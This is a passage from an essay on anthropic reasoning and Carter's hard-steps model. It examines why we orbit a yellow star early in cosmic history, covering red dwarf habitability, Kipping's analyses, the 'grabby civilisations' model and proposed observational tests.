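The second factor is Carter's truncated likelihood. The first is proportional to the chance of success, 1 − e^(−λT), so we cannot ignore it when estimating λ. Multiplying the two cancels Carter's correction and leaves the uncorrected likelihood, λe^(−λt). With the larger reference class, SSA therefore gives the same answer as SIA. Neal's star-beings have the same effect. If each star has trillions of them instead of a dozen, and they belong to our reference class, SSA alone gives even odds on the ring theory.

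The result for N sites is just as sensitive to the choice of class. With only observers in the class, our existence favours p = 1 over p = one in a million by 1.6 to 1 if there are a million sites. With microbes in the class, it favours p = 1 by a million to one. The requirement that the class be large enough seems to support including microbes. A class for learning what share of planets produce observers seems to need inhabitants of planets that don't produce them, just as Alice's class has to include the people in the UK who are not Welsh.

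The natural reply is that microbes cannot ask the question, so we could not have been microbes. Bostrom likewise excludes bacteria, plants and rocks. But Brewer and colleagues say that a reference class has no intrinsic connection to consciousness, and that one could apply the same reasoning to a rock. Even if we require some kind of mind, we still have to decide whether to include apes and crows. Suppose that animals like these live on many planets where no species builds a radio. The fact that we are a technological species is then evidence that the last step, to technology, is easy if the class includes such animals, and no evidence either way if it doesn't.

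Brewer and colleagues note that the unknown quantities in such problems usually depend on each other, and they give a general formula for that case. Their method is therefore consistent, but the claim that the class does not matter holds only for questions whose answers we believe are independent of the extra shares a larger class adds.

When the class contains only observers, FIC's results also depend heavily on the prior. With a million sites, a log-uniform prior on p keeps nearly all its weight on each order of magnitude from 1 down to about one in a million. With the 4 × 10^21 habitable-zone planets of the observable universe, that range extends another 15 orders of magnitude, and in a larger universe it could extend further. Claiming that intelligence is that rare requires both a prior that reaches that far and a reason to exclude from the class any creatures on planets where no civilisation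 arose.

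## What the model predicts for other stars and other eras

Carter built the hard-steps model to explain Earth's history, but it also predicts where and when other observers should live. If intelligence needs n hard steps, its chance of arising on a planet grows as the nth power of the time the planet stays habitable, so planets that stay habitable longest should have a disproportionate share of civilisations. These may be the planets of *red dwarfs*, the small, cool stars that make up about three quarters of all stars. The Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 Gyr, but a star of half its mass lasts about 100 Gyr, and the smallest last about 10,000 Gyr. If their planets stay habitable for much of that time, the model makes it surprising that we live around a yellow star, early in the history of the universe.

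Assuming Earth's window is 5.3 billion years, the table shows how likely intelligence is on planets with longer windows, as a multiple of its likelihood on Earth.

| Window | One hard step | Two hard steps | Four hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gyr | 1.9 | 3.6 | 13 |
| 53 Gyr | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 530 Gyr | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |

These multiples hold only while intelligence remains unlikely. Suppose that four equally hard steps give a planet like Earth one chance in a million of producing intelligence. A window 100 times as long would raise that chance to about 90%, or about 900,000 times the original. The full multiple of 100 million would put the chance above 1, which is impossible. If intelligence is already likely on planets like Earth, a longer window hardly raises the chance.

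### A yellow star and an early date

Our position is puzzling even without hard steps. Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, calculated how many habitable planets the universe will contain at each date from the rate of star formation, the mix of stellar masses and the lifetime of stars of each mass. They assumed that every habitable planet has the same chance of having life, and found that life is most likely around stars of about a tenth of the Sun's mass, 10 trillion years from now. The probability of existing as early as we do is only about 0.1% if small stars can support life, but the present is the most likely time if only stars close to the Sun's mass can. They add that a random delay before life begins would make the most likely time even later, and hard steps would lengthen that delay.

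Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf (2017), in *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star*, reached a milder conclusion. They assumed that a star's chance of having observers depends on its lifetime and on the width of its habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet can have liquid water. Red dwarfs have narrow habitable zones, so a red dwarf is 0.16 times as likely as a yellow star to have observers at present. Over all of time, it is 160 times as likely. They concluded that our orbiting a yellow star may be a fluke with odds of about one in 100.

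However, those figures compare one red dwarf with one yellow star. Red dwarfs outnumber yellow stars by 11 to 1 in their data, which also makes a random observer more likely to come from a red dwarf. Including this ratio, red dwarfs would have 1.8 times as many observers as yellow stars today, and about 1,800 times as many over all of time. The chance that a random observer from all of time lives around a yellow star is therefore closer to one in 1,800.

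*Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (Kipping, 2021) compares red dwarfs with a broader class of Sun-like stars. Red dwarfs are 5 times as numerous and live about 20 times as long. The paper treats the whole path to intelligence as a single random event, and the chance that it has happened rises with time and levels off at 1. If intelligence evolves quickly, nearly every habitable planet has it, and one observer in six lives around a Sun-like star. If it evolves slowly, only about one observer in 100 lives around one.

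Kipping considered the number of steps unimportant for this question, but the number matters a great deal if intelligence is rare. With two hard steps, the twentyfold difference in lifetime applies twice, and the figure of one in 100 becomes about one in 2,000. With four, it becomes about one in 800,000.

Besides luck, he found three possible explanations. Red dwarf planets might produce intelligence at less than a hundredth of the usual rate. Habitable planets might be at least 100 times scarcer around red dwarfs. Or their habitable windows might be less than a fifth as long as those around Sun-like stars. Hard steps make this last explanation easier to accept. With four hard steps, windows two thirds as long would be enough, because the power law also magnifies the effect of a shorter window.

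Planet counts do not yet show whether red dwarfs have fewer habitable planets than Sun-like stars do. In data from NASA's Kepler telescope, about 16% of red dwarfs have an Earth-sized planet at a temperate distance. Estimates for Sun-like stars range from about one such planet per hundred stars to more than one per star. Kepler also observed few of the smallest red dwarfs, which are the most numerous and live the longest.

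### Fitting both facts at once

*Solar Hegemony* (Kipping 2025) tested two kinds of explanation against the facts that we live when the universe is 13.8 Gyr old and orbit a star of one solar mass. The first is that stars below a certain mass have no observers, for whatever reason. The second is that planets past a certain age can no longer produce observers.

He simulated a million stars, drawing their birth dates from the history of star formation and their masses from the observed mix. A star became a possible home for observers 3 Gyr after it settled into steady burning, and stopped being one when it burned out or its planet reached the age limit. He weighted all possible homes equally, so the simulation left out the power law for hard steps. For 2,115 combinations of the two limits, he calculated how probable our date and our star would be.

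The table compares each explanation's fit with that of a model in which both limits can vary. The last two ratios follow from Kipping's published figures.

| Explanation | Limits at 95% confidence | Relative support |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | Mass above 0.45 Suns, age below 7,600 Gyr | 1 |
| Mass limit, with age limit fixed at 10 Gyr | Mass above 0.34 Suns | 1.3 |
| Mass limit alone | Mass above 0.59 Suns | 1.0 |
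| Age limit alone | Age below 210 Gyr | 1/33 |
| A deadline for the whole universe | Deadline before 310 Gyr | 1/70 |
| Luck | None | 1/1,600 |

An age limit alone fits poorly because it explains why we appeared so early but not why our star has the Sun's mass. Kipping prefers the version with an age limit of 10 Gyr, which agrees with a geological estimate of how long a planet like Earth stays active. Even this version rules out about two thirds of all stars as homes for observers.

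This result comes mostly from the data. The prior gave every mass limit from 0.08 to 1 Sun the same probability, which alone would put the limit above only 0.12 Suns with 95% confidence. But the mass of a single star always fits best with a limit just below it, so astronomers around a star of 0.6 Suns could run the same analysis and conclude that stars slightly smaller than theirs are barren.

The factor of 1,600 also depends on the Self-Sampling Assumption. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our position is not evidence for either view, because the number of observers around yellow stars today is the same whether or not red dwarfs have any. Kipping acknowledges that someone might assign a higher prior to a universe with observers around every star because it has more observers, and that this could outweigh his result. He regards such a strong prior as dogmatic.

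If planets stop producing observers at 10 Gyr, hard steps add much less to the puzzle of why we orbit a Sun-like star. For four hard steps, a red dwarf planet would have at most 13 times Earth's chance of producing observers, instead of 100 million times. With five red dwarfs for every Sun-like star, our chance of orbiting a Sun-like star would be about one in 60, which is low but not astonishing.

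### Whether red dwarf planets are hostile

In 2021, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that intelligent life would be 10^4 to 10^10 times as likely around a star lasting 1,000 Gyr as in a 5 Gyr window, depending on the number of transitions. Because we do not orbit a long-lived red dwarf, they concluded that something must make planets around these stars less suitable by a factor of more than 10,000. They predicted that climate models and other existing tools would confirm this.

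Several problems could make planets around red dwarfs less habitable. Flares from the star can strip away a planet's air. Red dwarfs are also much brighter during their first 0.2 to 2.5 Gyr, which could boil away the water of planets that later lie in the habitable zone. A planet in that zone orbits so closely that one side always faces the star, and its air might freeze on the dark side. But Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe a possible answer to each problem. In three-dimensional climate models, winds carry enough heat to keep the air from freezing. A planet with very deep oceans could lose a lot of water and still have seas, and an ozone layer could protect the surface from flares. To reduce habitability 10,000-fold, the problems would have to make nearly every planet uninhabitable.

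Astronomers have begun to check rocky planets for air with the James Webb Space Telescope. They work out how hot a planet's day side is from how much the light dims when the planet passes behind its star. Bare rock gets very hot, while an atmosphere carries some of the heat away. *Uniform Reinterpretation of Rocky Exoplanet Secondary Eclipse Observations* (2026) lists 18 rocky planets with published measurements, many of them consistent with dark, bare rock. *A Climate-Constrained Bayesian Inverse Method for JWST Rocky Exoplanet Eclipse Spectra* (2026) analyzes nine of those below about 430 °C and reports that seven are broadly consistent with having no air. Most of these planets are still too hot to be good guides to the habitable zone.

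Evidence for atmospheres on planets in the habitable zone is mixed. *JWST-TST DREAMS* (2025) reports four observations of TRAPPIST-1 e, which is about 40 light years away. The observations made a mostly hydrogen atmosphere very unlikely but could not show whether the planet has any atmosphere. In July 2026, astronomers announced the first detection of an atmosphere on a rocky planet in a habitable zone (Gohd, *Astronomers discover 1st atmosphere around a rocky Earth-like planet*, 2026). The planet, LHS 1140 b, orbits a red dwarf and has helium-rich air.

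This discovery rules out the simplest version of the prediction, in which red dwarfs leave almost all their planets airless. If only one planet in 10,000 kept its air, astronomers would have had less than a 1% chance of finding one among the first 50 they examined. But helium is not evidence of oxygen or life, and the planet could still be hostile to complex life.

Further surveys of atmospheres will not come close to measuring a factor of 10,000. The 500-hour Rocky Worlds programme is observing up to 12 planets around red dwarfs, and *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set* (2026) covers its first target. Even if all 12 had no atmosphere, as many as 22% of such planets could still have one. Today's telescopes also cannot examine temperate rocky planets around Sun-like stars for comparison.

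### A deadline set by other civilisations

Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance without assuming that red dwarf planets are hostile to life. They point out that many of the proposed problems with these planets matter little on ocean worlds, which seem to be common. Anyone who excludes small stars on these grounds has to assume that intelligence can evolve only along a path much like Earth's.

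If intelligence requires six hard steps, the model places us among the earliest 11% of civilisations, even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 Gyr. It places us among the earliest 1% if some planets stay habitable for more than 1,000 Gyr and small stars are as suitable as large ones.

Their explanation is that most of the later civilisations will never appear. In their three-parameter model, some civilisations, which they call "grabby", spread in every direction at the same speed. They visibly change the regions they occupy, prevent others like us from arising there, and stop only where they meet each other. Once they have filled space, no new civilisations arise under an empty sky, even though red dwarfs will last for trillions more years.

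| Parameter | How they estimate it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power of time by which the chance of a new expanding civilisation grows | Number of hard steps in Earth's history | 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Rate at which such civilisations arise | Our date, treated as typical of their starting dates | About one per million galaxies |
| Speed of expansion | We see no regions that they have changed | More than half the speed of light |

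The speed estimate comes from a selection effect. If civilisations expand almost as fast as light, they arrive soon after their light does, so few observers have time to see them coming. Slower expansion would leave huge altered regions visible in most skies.

With these estimates, expanding civilisations already occupy 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 0.2 to 2 billion years. The model is discouraging for searches within our galaxy. Another civilisation can have existed here only if fewer than about one in 10,000 civilisations go on to expand. For one to be active here now, the share must be below one in ten million, assuming that each civilisation lasts a million years.

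The model takes our date as an input, so it does not predict it. A species that appeared at 30 Gyr could have used the same method to infer a lower rate and a later deadline. In the history the model describes, a date like ours is ordinary. Hanson and colleagues argue that our date is valid evidence even if we never expand, provided that we might. That is reasonable if we are typical of the civilisations that do expand. But they assume that a species with radio takes less than 10 million years to become one that crosses between galaxies, and it may take longer.

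We also don't know whether any civilisation can expand this way. Hanson and colleagues base their case on the tendency of species and cultures on Earth to spread into empty territory, and only a small minority of civilisations would need to expand. But those few would have to keep expanding at over half the speed of light for billions of years, and we have no example of anything that does.

The Sun's age is one of two facts about it that fit the model less well. Under the power law, an older planet is more likely to have produced a civilisation by now, because it has had more time. With six hard steps, a planet habitable for 10 Gyr has about 140 times the chance of one habitable for 4.4 Gyr. Hanson and colleagues find that if planets can last more than about 20 Gyr, fewer than 10% of the civilisations that have arisen by now have a star as young as ours, unless there are about four steps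 or fewer. They suggest that either there were fewer steps or some happened around an older star before life reached Earth. A deadline cannot explain the Sun's youth, because it removes only civilisations that arise later than we did.

A deadline only partly explains the other fact, the Sun's mass. It cuts off the long future of red dwarfs, but they still outnumber Sun-like stars, so at best about one observer in six would live around a star like ours. For this reason, a universal deadline did poorly in Kipping's comparison, although it still did about 20 times better than luck. But his test allowed deadlines hundreds of billions of years away, and a deadline as close as the one Hanson and colleagues propose would fit our date better.

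The date of our appearance would also be less surprising if there were fewer than six steps. The longest recent estimates of how long Earth will stay habitable imply only about two. If planets also rarely stay habitable for more than 10 Gyr, we would have little need for a deadline to explain our date.

### When red dwarf observers might live

Our early date and our yellow star are not independent clues. The number of habitable planets around stars like the Sun peaks at about the present, so observers who know they live around such a star should expect a date like ours. Brewer and colleagues show that the probability of our evidence therefore depends on the share of all observers who live around yellow stars and on when those observers live. The dates of red dwarf observers cancel out of the calculation.

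Our position therefore counts against a universe in which red dwarfs have nearly all the observers, but it is compatible with most of their observers living in the distant future. It is also mild evidence against red dwarfs having more observers than yellow stars. With the same prior as in the example of Wales and the United States, the probability that they do would fall from one half to one quarter.

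The date when we appeared is evidence about when civilisations appear around red dwarfs only if we already believe that similar causes set the timing there and around yellow stars like the Sun. The hard-steps model makes this assumption when it uses the same steps and rates everywhere. Someone who thinks that evolution works very differently around red dwarfs can't infer their timing from ours. Brewer and colleagues add that we might orbit a yellow star because civilisations around yellow stars have more members, even if there are more civilisations around red dwarfs.

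### Findings for and against hard steps

The discovery that red dwarf planets are good places for complex life would be the strongest evidence against a long list of hard steps. If their habitable windows also lasted as long as their stars, we would have about a one in 800,000 chance of living around a Sun-like star if intelligence required four hard steps, compared with one in six if it evolves easily. The finding would then favour easy evolution by more than 100,000 to 1. If all planets stopped producing observers at 10 Gyr, the ratio would be only about 10 to 1. Someone who rejects the Self-Sampling Assumption could dismiss both ratios.

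Evidence that red dwarf planets are hostile to life would support the hard-steps model much less. The model predicts that they are hostile, but flares, lost oceans and poor light for photosynthesis are also reasons to expect this, whether or not any step in evolution is improbable.

A better test would use the ages of planets with signs of life. The chance that a planet has completed r hard steps grows as the rth power of its age. If oxygen-rich air requires two hard steps, planets that have been habitable for 8 Gyr should have it four times as often as those habitable for 4 Gyr, and it should be rare at both ages. If no step is hard, oxygen-rich air should be common on old planets, as Mills and colleagues predict. This test does not depend on how we count observers, because the planets we examine don't need to have any. It would take dozens of detections around stars of known age, and if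 the steps are very hard, there may be no planets with signs of life within reach.

The model can also be tested on Mars. Longer windows are more probable under the model, and so is an early start for life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that a start 4.4 Gya is two to seven times as likely as one 3.8 Gya. Mars may have been habitable 100 million years before Earth had oceans, so they predict that any life on Mars began extremely early and shares an ancestor with life on Earth. Evidence of a separate origin would contradict that prediction and would also be evidence against a hard first step.
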